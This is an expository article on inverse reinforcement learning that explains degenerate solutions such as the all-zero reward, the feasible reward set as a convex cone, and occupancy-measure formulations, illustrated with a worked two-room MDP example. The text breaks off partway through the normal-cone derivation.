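# Degenerate solutions and the feasible reward set in inverse reinforcement learning

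## Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from an agent's behaviour, the reward that the agent is pursuing. The agent, called the expert, can be a person, an animal or a machine. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer writes down the reward, a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Economists face a problem similar to IRL when they infer a buyer's preferences from their purchases.

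Russell (1998) proposed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and two years later Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also encountered a difficulty that theorists have studied since, which they called degeneracy. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and some, such as a reward of zero everywhere, fit any behaviour. Most methods of the next two decades dealt with this by adding a rule that picks out one reward. A later line of work, which took shape with Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, instead studies the set of all rewards that fit, called the feasible reward set.

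### Markov decision processes

Both approaches model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ. The transition probabilities, also called the dynamics, give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

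Authors differ on what the reward may depend on. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists rewards on states alone, on state-action pairs, and on triples that include the resulting state. A reward on states alone is the special case of r(s, a) in which every action in a state has the same reward.

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. Its value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards:

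V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting at s₀ = s and following π.

The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first, whatever π would have done, and follows π from then on. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

In words, the value of an action is what it pays now plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. For a fixed policy and finitely many states these are linear equations. Write r_π for the list of average one-step rewards under the policy, P_π for the matrix of its state-to-state probabilities and I for the identity matrix, and the solution is

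V^π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π.

The values of a fixed policy are therefore linear in the reward. Doubling the reward doubles every value, and the value of a state under the sum of two rewards is the sum of its values under each.

The advantage A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is the change in expected return when the agent takes action a once in state s and then follows π, instead of following π from the start. A policy is optimal exactly when no action has a positive advantage in any state. Checking one-step changes is enough because if none of them helps in any state, no combination of them helps either.

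The occupancy measure separates the policy from the reward. It is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair, from some given starting state or distribution of starting states:

d^π(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The entries of the occupancy measure d^π add up to 1/(1 − γ), though some authors rescale them to add up to 1. Without rescaling, the value of the policy from the start is the sum of r(s, a) d^π(s, a) over all state-action pairs, so the policy affects this value only through d^π.

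Some problems stop after a fixed number of steps H, the horizon, so they need no discounting. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) work in this setting and let the reward, policy and dynamics vary with the step h. The first Bellman equation becomes Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_s′ p_h(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′), with V_{H+1} = 0 because there is no reward after the last step.

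### Two rooms

A simple example is a world with two rooms, L and R, and two actions. "Move" always takes the agent to the other room, and "stay" always leaves it where it is. The discount factor is 0.5. The expert moves when in L and stays when in R, so it ends up in R and remains there.

Suppose the reward is 1 for each step in R and 0 for each step in L. Starting from R, the expert receives 1 at every step, so V(R) = 1 + 0.5 V(R), which gives V(R) = 2. Starting from L, the expert receives 0 on the first step and is in R on the second, so V(L) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The Q-values and advantages follow from the first Bellman equation.

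| Room | Action | Next room | Reward | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | move (expert) | R | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L | stay | L | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| R | stay (expert) | R | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| R | move | L | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

No advantage is positive, so the expert is optimal under this reward. In either room, taking one wrong action and then following the expert's policy lowers the value by 0.5. The occupancy measure gives the same values. Starting from L, the pair (L, move) has weight 1 and the pair (R, stay) has weight 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which is also 1. Multiplying each weight by its reward and adding gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1, the value of L.

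With a horizon of three steps and no discounting, the values from R would be 3, 2 and 1 at successive steps, and those from L would be 2, 1 and 0. On the final step, both actions are equally good in either room, because the reward depends only on the current room and no later rewards count. The expert's last action therefore gives no evidence about which room has the reward.

### Reversing the problem

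Russell's 1998 formulation of the inverse problem was broader than the MDP setting. The learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs where these matter, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. It must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell restricted the problem to MDPs and assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal.

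Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues later formally defined an IRL problem as an MDP without its reward, paired with an expert's policy. A reward is feasible if it makes the expert's policy optimal in that MDP. For the two rooms, this means deleting the last three columns of the table and working out what could go in the first of those three.

Russell asked for *the* reward function, as though the behaviour determined it uniquely, but the formal definition requires only *a* reward that passes a test. This difference matters because the expert's actual reward passes if the expert really is optimal, but the definition allows other rewards to pass too.

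Optimality is a strong assumption to make about human experts. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume only that the expert is trying to maximise some reward, without necessarily succeeding. Most of the theory of feasible rewards still assumes that the expert is optimal, which gives an exact test of whether a reward is feasible.

### Why the reward and not only the policy

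If the expert's behaviour is good, a learner could simply copy it. Behavioural cloning does this by treating the expert's choices as labelled examples and fitting a map from states to actions. Inferring a reward first is less direct, so it needs a justification. Parr (2024), in the lecture *Learning From Observing Behavior*, notes that cloning is simple but performs poorly in states missing from the training data and when the environment changes.

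One reason to infer a reward is to explain behaviour. Arora and Doshi recount that Russell hoped for computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) mention bee foraging and birdsong, two cases that Ng and Russell had discussed. Unlike a table of an animal's choices, a reward that accounts for them is a hypothesis about what the animal is after. Such a hypothesis can also help predict behaviour. Arora and Doshi cite work that forecast taxi routes and work that learned patrollers' preferences in order to slip past them.

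People are also bad at writing rewards down. In Abbeel and Ng's example, highway driving means trading off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and many other factors. A reward function needs an exact weight for each, and Abbeel and Ng say they could not state those weights with any confidence, even though they can drive competently. Demonstrating the task is easier. In an early success that Arora and Doshi describe, researchers used recorded flight data to learn an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used the learned reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

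For the theory, the most important reason to recover a reward is transfer. Abbeel and Ng write that reinforcement learning is founded on the presupposition that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". More recently, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of IRL as recovering rewards that carry over to environments with different dynamics.

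Suppose the two actions in the two-room example swap effects, so that "move" leaves the agent in place and "stay" sends it to the other room. An agent that copies the expert's policy chooses "move" in L, remains there, and collects 0 forever. An agent given a reward of 1 in R can recompute its policy for the new dynamics. It will choose "stay" in L and "move" in R, and recover the old values of 1 and 2.

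That argument assumes that the learner has found the right reward, and a feasible one may not be enough. Consider a reward that gives 1 whenever the agent does what the expert did (move in L, stay in R) and 0 otherwise. In the original rooms the expert receives 1 at every step, the maximum possible, so the reward is feasible. After the wires are crossed, the reward still gives 1 for choosing "move" in L, so an agent that maximises it stays in L for ever. Maximising this reward amounts to behavioural cloning, so the reward transfers no better than the copied policy. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues make the general point that two rewards can induce the same expert policy in one environment and different optimal policies in another. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is motivated by the same concern, that without a unique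 reward it is unclear whether a learned one will transfer at all.

This ambiguity is harmless when the goal is only to match the expert in the same environment. Abbeel and Ng guarantee performance close to the expert's, while acknowledging that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone wants to interpret the reward or use it in another environment, which are the reasons for inferring a reward in the first place.

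### What the learner gets to see

In the formal problem, the learner knows the expert's whole policy, meaning the action the expert would choose in every state, including states it would seldom or never reach. Real data usually consist of trajectories, which are finite records of the states the expert visited and the actions it took there. Ng and Russell's first two algorithms require the entire policy, while their third uses a finite set of trajectories, which they regarded as the more realistic case.

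In the two-room example, a trajectory that starts in R is "stay, stay, stay" however long the recording runs, and contains no information about what the expert would do in L. A trajectory that starts in L reveals the whole policy in two steps, so long as the learner knows that the expert is deterministic. If the expert sometimes chooses at random, an action missing from the record may be one that the expert avoids or one that has not come up yet. A third arrangement, between full knowledge of the policy and trajectories, lets the learner pick any state and ask what the expert does there.

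In classical IRL, as Arora and Doshi describe it, the learner is given the transition probabilities. When they are unknown, the learner has to estimate them, and demonstrations are a poor source because they only show where the expert's own actions lead. Someone who watches the expert leave L never learns what "stay" does there, but the inference depends on it. If both actions in L led to R, the expert's choice of "move" would be no evidence that R is the better room.

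Theorists often get around this by giving the learner a generative model, an oracle that returns a sampled next state for any state-action pair. In the work of Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, each query also returns an expert action in that state. The learner then estimates p(s′ | s, a) as the fraction of queries on (s, a) that returned s′, and assumes a uniform distribution over next states for pairs it has never queried. In harder settings, the learner must collect samples by moving through the environment, or is limited to an existing dataset.

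All of these are sources of error, and more data would reduce many of them. The ambiguity is different because it remains even in the most favourable case, where the learner knows exactly the dynamics of the two rooms and the expert's choice in each. Two rewards discussed earlier fit these choices, one for being in R and one for imitation, but they lead to different behaviour once the wires are crossed. Which other rewards are consistent with an expert who moves in L and stays in R?

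## Why the all-zero reward explains any behaviour

A reward of zero for every action in every state is feasible for any expert in any environment. Under it every policy has value zero everywhere, so all policies are optimal. In the matrix form from the previous section, V^π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ · 0 = 0 for every π. Ng and Russell made this observation when they introduced their algorithms. The zero reward explains the expert in the two rooms, an expert that does the exact opposite, and one that chooses its actions at random.

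Any other constant reward also makes every policy optimal. If every action in every state gives the same reward c, then every policy receives c at each step and has value c/(1 − γ). With c = 1 and γ = 0.5, all policies have value 2 from either room. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a constant as background reward, which cannot affect the agent's decisions because the agent receives it whatever it does. The argument holds only if the rewards continue forever. In a maze that ends at the exit, a reward of −1 per step favours a quick exit because the steps after the exit give 0, so the reward is not really constant.

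### Every degenerate reward

Constants are still only a small part of the class. Choose any number V(s) for each state and set

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Every reward of this form is degenerate, and every degenerate reward on state-action pairs has this form.

The formula always gives a degenerate reward because its terms cancel along a trajectory. At each step the agent receives V of its current state minus the discounted V of the next state. At the following step it receives V of that next state, which, once discounted, cancels the amount just subtracted. Over T steps, everything cancels except V at the starting state and a final term, γ^T V(s_T), which shrinks to zero as T grows. Every policy therefore has value V(s) from state s. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) uses the same cancellation to explain why potential shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged, and applying potential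 shaping to the all-zero reward produces a degenerate reward.

Conversely, suppose every policy is optimal under r, and let V be their shared value function. For any state s and action a, some policy chooses a in s. Since that policy also has value V, its Bellman equation at s is V(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′). Rearranging gives the formula.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same class of rewards from a more general theorem. They call a reward trivial if all policies have the same expected return under it. They prove that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when three operations can turn one into the other: potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. Multiplication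 leaves the zero reward unchanged, so the trivial rewards are those that the other two operations can produce from it. For example, an action that leads to either room with equal probability could give a reward of 1 on arrival in L and −1 on arrival in R. These average to zero, so the action's reward is simply zero when rewards depend only on the state and action.

In the two rooms, take V(L) = 1 and V(R) = 2, with γ = 0.5 as before.

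| Room | Action | Next room | Reward | Discounted value of next room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | move (expert) | R | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L | stay | L | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| R | stay (expert) | R | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| R | move | L | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Both actions tie in each room, although someone who read only the reward column would guess that the agent prefers R to L and likes leaving R best of all. Starting from L, an agent that stays there forever collects 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of 1. If it moves to R and stays, it collects 0 and then 1 per step, which also comes to 1. If it moves back and forth, it collects 0, 1.5, 0, 1.5 and so on, and the discounted total is again 1. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common misstatement that shaping adds no reward around a loop. Single steps around a loop can carry positive shaping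 rewards, but looping gains nothing because the discounted sum from a given start is the same for every policy.

The two-room reward has four entries, but two numbers, V(L) and V(R), determine every degenerate reward. In general, as *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes, these rewards form a subspace with one dimension per state. If the reward may depend only on the room, the two entries for L must be equal. Then V(L) − 0.5 V(R) = 0.5 V(L), so V(L) = V(R), and only constant rewards remain.

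### What is wrong with a degenerate answer

A degenerate reward meets the formal definition of a solution because the expert's policy is optimal under it, but it would meet that definition whatever the expert did. There are four deterministic policies in the two rooms, and the zero reward is a solution whichever one the expert follows. Similarly, if a biologist concluded that bees are indifferent between all flight paths, no observed flight could refute the theory, and the biologist could not use it to predict where a bee will go next.

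The all-zero reward is also useless for planning, because every policy is optimal under it. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) calls degenerate rewards feasible in theory but undesirable in practice, because they fail to separate the expert's policy from others. A planning algorithm given such a reward will return whichever policy its tie-breaking rule picks, perhaps one that takes the first listed action in every state.

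The zero reward still gives no guidance in a new environment. The reward in the table is worse because its guidance is arbitrary. Suppose again that "move" and "stay" swap effects. "Move" in R now keeps the agent in R and gives a reward of 1.5 every time, so the optimal policy is to go to R and remain there. This preference for R comes entirely from the numbers someone picked for V, not from the expert, although it looks like a successful transfer of the expert's goal. Choosing V(L) = 2 and V(R) = 1 would have fitted the expert equally well, but it gives the mirror-image rewards 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which send the agent to L for good after the swap.

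This happens because the table records the average reward of each action under the old dynamics. Skalse and Abate point out that replacing a reward on (s, a, s′) with its average over next states is valid for only one set of transition probabilities. A reward of V(s) − γV(s′), where s′ is the room the agent actually reaches, would have remained degenerate after the swap.

### Why simple bans fail

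The obvious repair is to forbid the zero reward. A learner could then return 0.001 everywhere, which is no better.

Fixing the scale of the reward also fails, because scale is only part of the problem in an MDP. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. This rules out the all-zero reward but allows a constant reward of 1/(|S||A|), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. In the two rooms, that is 0.25 for each of the four pairs. Kim and colleagues warn that a linear program with only the feasibility constraints still allows such rewards, and that a solver may return one depending on its objective or tie-breaking rule. Normalisation works better in inverse optimisation, where the task is to infer the objective of an optimisation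 problem from its solutions. According to *Inverse Optimization* (2021), rescaling an objective there does not change its solutions, and a normalisation constraint often removes this difficulty easily.

Amin and Singh use a stricter normalisation that shifts and rescales every non-constant reward so that its smallest value is 0 and its largest is 1. No constant reward can have that form. Their rewards depend only on states, so in the two rooms this would be enough to rule out degenerate rewards. It is not enough when rewards depend on state-action pairs, because dividing the table's rewards by 1.5 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which meet the normalisation but are still degenerate.

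A learner that knows the dynamics could also exclude every reward of the form V(s) − γE[V(s′)], but rewards arbitrarily close to that form would still be feasible. For example, adding 0.001 to the table's reward for each step in R gives rewards of 0, 0.5, 1.001 and 1.501. The expert's policy is now the only optimal one, but a wrong action lowers the value by only 0.0005, when the values themselves are around 1 and 2. An exact planner would recover the expert's policy from this reward, but an error of a few thousandths in an estimated transition probability could reverse the result. Normalising does not help either, since the degenerate part can make up nearly all of the reward's permitted size. There is no smallest positive gap to use as a cutoff, so the learner has to choose a minimum or look for the largest gap available, which is the idea behind margins.

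A reward can also be uninformative in just one state. Suppose leaving R has reward −1 and every other action has reward 0. This reward is not degenerate, and the expert is optimal under it, but "move" and "stay" are equally good in L, so the reward cannot explain why the expert moved.

### Whether the definition is to blame

Perhaps the data are adequate and the definition of a solution is too loose, because it allows other policies to tie with the expert's. Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one would rule out all the degenerate rewards, along with the one that is empty only in L, without any new data.

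The stricter definition would also reject correct rewards. In the three-step version of the two-room example, both actions tie on the last step under every reward that depends only on the room. The stricter definition would therefore reject all of these rewards, including the reward of 1 in R, which may be the one the expert is pursuing. The same problem arises with a driver who has two equally good routes home.

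Another option is to keep the definition and show the learner every action that is optimal for the expert in each state, including those it did not take. The zero reward would then fit only an expert for whom every action is optimal in every state. Skalse and Abate show that this full list determines which policies are optimal. They also show that under any rule that sometimes leaves out an optimal action, some pair of rewards will produce the same observations but have different sets of optimal policies. For example, staying may have been equally good for an expert that moves in L, and the recording would look the same. The fault therefore lies partly in the data. However the definition treats ties, a record of what the expert did does not show whether it had an equally good alternative.

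The agent's true reward might even be zero. Amin and Singh point out that such an agent may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent that wants to be in R. An algorithm guaranteed to answer "zero" for the indifferent agent would also have to answer "zero" for the agent that wants to be in R, because the observations are identical, and that second answer would be wrong. Amin and Singh therefore count an algorithm as successful if it identifies every non-constant reward, up to a shift and a change of scale, and they let it return anything when the true reward is constant. This seems the right error to accept, because an agent that is indifferent to everything loses nothing when someone misreads its goals.

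The dilemma depends on the assumption that an expert may break ties however it likes. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) avoids constant-reward explanations by adding a term to the agent's objective. In its usual form, this term favours randomness, so an agent with no reward to pursue would choose uniformly at random.

### Uninformative rewards and conflicting ones

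Even if a learner could rule out every degenerate reward, two candidates from the previous section would remain: a reward of 1 for being in R, and a reward of 1 for doing what the expert did. The expert's policy is the only optimal one under both, and a wrong action loses 0.5 under the first and 1 under the second. But if the actions swap effects, the two rewards make different actions optimal.

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses "degeneracy" for both difficulties, but they need separate treatment because solving one does not solve the other. If the learner watches the expert again after the swap and sees it head for R, the learner can rule out the imitation reward but not the zero reward. Amin and Singh observe that the zero reward will remain consistent with any number of further experiments in any environments. A strict rule about ties eliminates the zero reward immediately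 but does not resolve the conflict between R and imitation.

Amin and Singh classify both constant rewards and changes of units as "representational" unidentifiability, which they consider unavoidable but in some ways superficial. They call ambiguity between meaningfully different reward functions "experimental" unidentifiability, and show that observing the agent in more environments can reduce it.

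Methods that deal only with degenerate solutions can therefore still return conflicting ones. Arora and Doshi conclude that several algorithms rule out degenerate rewards but cannot entirely avoid ambiguous output. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that the reward is not unique under any of the three usual models of the expert, one optimal and two noisy. For the two noisy models, Skalse and Abate prove that the reward is determined up to potential shaping when rewards depend on states and actions. A degenerate reward thus no longer explains a noisy expert's behaviour by itself, but adding one to the expert's true reward leaves that behaviour unchanged. If the true reward is 1 in R, adding the rewards in the table gives 0, 0.5, 2 and 2.5. The largest of these is for leaving R, although leaving R still makes the agent 0.5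 worse off overall.

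## The full set of rewards that make the expert optimal

For an expert that moves in L and stays in R, the feasible rewards discussed so far are the degenerate rewards, a reward of 1 for being in R, a reward of 1 for imitating the expert, and a few mixtures. The full set is infinite, but a finite number of linear inequalities describes it exactly. Theorists have written those inequalities in several ways, starting with the simplest kind of reward.

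### Rewards on states alone

Ng and Russell gave the first description in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for a deterministic expert and a reward R(s) that depends only on the state. Write P_E for the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the expert's policy, and P_a for the matrix that results from taking action a in every state. The expert is optimal exactly when

(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

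Here R is the list of rewards, and the inequality must hold in every row, with one row per state.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, begins the proof from the fact that an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value in every state. When the reward depends only on the state, Q^E(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V^E(s′). R(s) is the same for every action, so it cancels when actions are compared, as does γ if it is positive. The average value of the next state must therefore be at least as high under the expert's action as under any other. Written for all states at once, this is P_E V^E ≥ P_a V^E. The expert's values are linear in the reward, V^E = (I − γP_E)⁻¹ R, and substituting this gives the theorem. Every step is reversible, so the condition is sufficient as well as necessary.

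The inverse matrix (I − γP_E)⁻¹ equals I + γP_E + γ²P_E² + …, so its entry in row s and column s′ is the discounted number of visits the expert makes to s′ when it starts in s. Each row of (P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹ therefore gives the extra discounted visits to each state that result from taking the expert's action now instead of a, if the agent follows the expert from the next step on in both cases. For the expert to be optimal, the sum of these extra visits, weighted by the rewards, must be at least zero in every row.

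In the two rooms, with γ = 0.5 and the rows and columns in the order L, R, the matrices are

P_E = [0 1; 0 1] and (I − 0.5P_E)⁻¹ = [1 1; 0 2].

In L, the expert's action leads to R and "stay" leads to L, so the row of P_E − P_stay for L is (−1, 1). Multiplying this row by the inverse matrix leaves it unchanged. The choice in R gives the same row, so both inequalities reduce to R(R) ≥ R(L), where R(R) is the reward in room R. On a plane with one axis for each room's reward, the feasible rewards fill a half-plane, and the constant rewards lie along its edge. If the reward depends only on the state, the expert's behaviour therefore shows only that room R is at least as good as room L.

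We learn even less from some experts. If the expert moves in both rooms, its choice in L requires R(R) ≥ R(L) and its choice in R requires R(L) ≥ R(R), so only constant rewards are feasible. The same is true of an expert that stays in both rooms. Two of the four deterministic policies therefore have no informative explanation if the reward depends only on the room.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat each row of the theorem as a point in space. A non-zero feasible reward is then a direction for which all the points lie on one side of a plane through the origin, or on the plane itself. The paper distinguishes three regimes, but only two can occur. In one, which includes the example of the expert who heads for R, some reward makes the expert's action strictly best in every state. In the other, which includes the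 example of the expert who moves in both rooms, every feasible reward leaves a tie in at least one state. In the third regime, the points would surround the origin and no non-zero reward would be feasible. This is impossible because each row of the inverse matrix adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so the extra visits always sum to zero and a constant reward satisfies every inequality with equality.

### Rewards on states and actions

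When the reward can depend on the action, the immediate reward no longer cancels. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues work from the advantage instead. The expert is optimal exactly when the advantage is zero for every action it takes and zero or negative for every action it never takes. They turn this test into an explicit formula. A reward is feasible if and only if there are numbers V(s), of any sign, and penalties ζ(s, a) ≥ 0 such that

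r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − ζ(s, a),

where ζ(s, a) = 0 for every action that the expert takes in s with positive probability.

Every feasible reward has this form because the Bellman equation for the expert's policy can be rearranged into r(s, a) = Q^E(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V^E(s′). Q^E(s, a) is V^E(s) plus the advantage, so setting V = V^E and ζ equal to minus the advantage gives the formula. Because the expert is optimal, the penalties are non-negative and are zero on the expert's own actions.

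Conversely, any V and any penalties that meet the conditions give a reward that makes the expert optimal. The expert never incurs a penalty, so it collects only the degenerate part of the reward, which is worth V(s) from state s. Any other action has Q^E(s, a) = V(s) − ζ(s, a), which is no higher. No action therefore has a positive advantage, which is sufficient for optimality.

The argument also shows that V and ζ are unique for each feasible reward. V must be the expert's value function, and ζ(s, a) must be the action gap, which is the value lost by taking a once and then following the expert. We can therefore construct a feasible reward by choosing the expert's values and gaps freely and computing r. We can also easily test a given reward by solving the linear equations for the expert's values and then checking the sign of each gap.

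The table breaks the two rival explanations of the expert's behavior into values and penalties. A reward for being in R gives V(L) = 1 and V(R) = 2, with a penalty of 0.5 in each room. A reward for imitation gives a value of 2 and a penalty of 1 in each room.

| Room | Action | V(s) − 0.5V(s′) | Penalty | Reward for being in R | V(s) − 0.5V(s′) | Penalty | Reward for imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
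| L | move (expert) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L | stay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R | stay (expert) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R | move | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first column of V(s) − 0.5V(s′) is the degenerate reward from the previous section. Subtracting the two penalties from it gives a sensible reward for being in R. The imitation reward is a constant 1 minus a penalty of 1 for every departure from the expert.

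Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues point out that the dynamics affect only the shaping part of the formula, which is built from V, and the expert's policy affects only the penalty part, by determining which actions may carry a penalty. The exact probabilities in the policy don't matter because, as Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli note, an optimal expert plays an action with nonzero probability only if the action is optimal. An expert that moves in L 99 times out of 100 therefore has the same feasible set as one that moves there half the time. If an expert has some chance of taking every action in every state, no penalties are possible and only the degenerate rewards are left.

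Ng and Russell's theorem is a special case of the formula. If all actions in a state must have the same reward, the penalty for an action must equal the expected discounted next-state value lost by taking it instead of the expert's action, which in matrix form is γ(P_E − P_a)V. Requiring this penalty to be non-negative gives their inequality. In the two-room example, the same-reward requirement makes both penalties equal to 0.5(V(R) − V(L)), so they can't be adjusted separately.

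Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the formula to problems with a finite horizon. Each step h has its own values and penalties, and the discount disappears:

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) − ζ_h(s, a), with V_{H+1} = 0.

Their printed lemma has a plus sign before the sum, but the Bellman equation requires a minus. On the last step the sum is zero, so the reward is V_H(s) minus the penalty. A state-only reward must have zero penalty on that step, which is why the expert's last action in the three-step example gave no evidence about the rooms.

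### The shape of the set

Multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number multiplies its values and penalties by the same number, and adding two feasible rewards adds their values and penalties. The penalties stay non-negative in both cases, so the resulting rewards are also feasible. The feasible set is therefore a convex cone, so it contains all positive multiples, sums and averages of its members.

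The cone of feasible rewards does not come to a point. If a reward and its negative are both feasible, then the penalties and their negatives are all non-negative, so every penalty is zero. The rewards whose negatives are also feasible are therefore exactly the degenerate rewards. They form the largest subspace inside the cone, and the cone extends without limit in every direction within that subspace, just as a wedge between two walls can extend forever along the line where the walls meet.

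In the two rooms, a reward has four entries, and its new coordinates are V(L), V(R) and the penalties for staying in L and for leaving R. The values can be any real numbers, and the penalties can be any non-negative numbers. The cone is therefore the product of a plane of values and a quarter-plane of penalties. It has the full four dimensions, and if both penalties are positive, any small enough change to the reward gives another feasible reward. For any deterministic expert, there are |S| values and |S|(|A| − 1) penalties, so the cone has the full |S||A| dimensions. Each additional action that the expert sometimes takes in a state must have zero penalty, which reduces the dimension by one.

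If all the penalties are positive, the expert's policy is the only optimal one. If a penalty is zero, another action ties with the expert's in that state, and the reward lies on the boundary of the cone. The earlier example reward, which is −1 for leaving R and 0 otherwise, gives every state a value of zero. Its penalty is 1 in R and 0 in L, so it lies on one of the cone's two walls.

Each of the |A|^|S| deterministic policies has its own cone of rewards that make it optimal. These cones cover the whole space of rewards because every reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, and they overlap only at their boundaries, where policies tie. A learner that watches a deterministic expert finds out which cone the reward is in. With ten states and four actions there are about a million cones, so this rules out many rewards, but the remaining cone still has 40 dimensions.

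Rewards within a cone can differ in three ways. The previous section covered two of them, scale and shaping, which here is the choice of V. Neither changes how policies rank under the given dynamics.

The third source is the size of the penalties, and it is the most serious because it affects how the other policies compare even in the original environment. Suppose the agent starts in L. The shaping part gives every policy the same total, so only the penalties separate them. An agent that stays in L forever incurs the penalty there at every step, so its discounted total penalty is 2ζ(L, stay). An agent that moves at every step incurs the penalty for leaving R on every second step, so its total is (0.5 + 0.125 + …) = 2/3 of ζ(R, move). With both penalties at 0.5, the total is 1 for staying in L and 1/3 for moving at every step. With penalties of 0.1 in L and 3 in R, the totals are 0.2 for staying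 and 2 for moving, so the order reverses. If something prevented the agent from following the expert's policy, the better of these two substitutes would depend on which feasible reward it was given. As Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues put it, seeing the expert play an action establishes that the action is optimal, but not how suboptimal the others are.

### Visit frequencies and the normal cone

The feasible set can also be described in terms of occupancy measures. This description comes from linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints.

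Let μ(s) be the probability of starting in state s. The discounted visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

Σ_a d(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} p(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′).

Any non-negative d that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy, namely the policy that chooses a in s with probability proportional to d(s, a). The solutions form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polyhedron, whose corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. The value of a policy from the start is the sum of r(s, a)d(s, a) over all states and actions, so ordinary planning means finding the point of the polytope that lies furthest in the direction r.

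In the inverse problem, the point is given and the direction is unknown. Kim and colleagues describe the feasible rewards, before normalising them, as the *normal cone* of the polytope at the expert's occupancy measure d_E. This is the set of all r for which

Σ_{s,a} r(s, a)(d_E(s, a) − d(s, a)) ≥ 0 for every d in the polytope.

At a corner of a polygon, the normal cone is the set of directions in which that corner is the polygon's furthest point. The sharper the corner, the wider the cone.

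When the agent starts in L, the polytope for the two rooms is a triangle. Its corners correspond to the expert, an agent that stays in L, and an agent that moves at every step.

| Policy | (L, move) | (L, stay) | (R, stay) | (R, move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in L | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Move at every step | 4/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

It is enough to compare the expert with the other two corners, because every other point of the triangle is an average of the three. After clearing the fractions, this gives two inequalities:

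r(L, move) + r(R, stay) ≥ 2r(L, stay)

3r(R, stay) ≥ r(L, move) + 2r(R, move)

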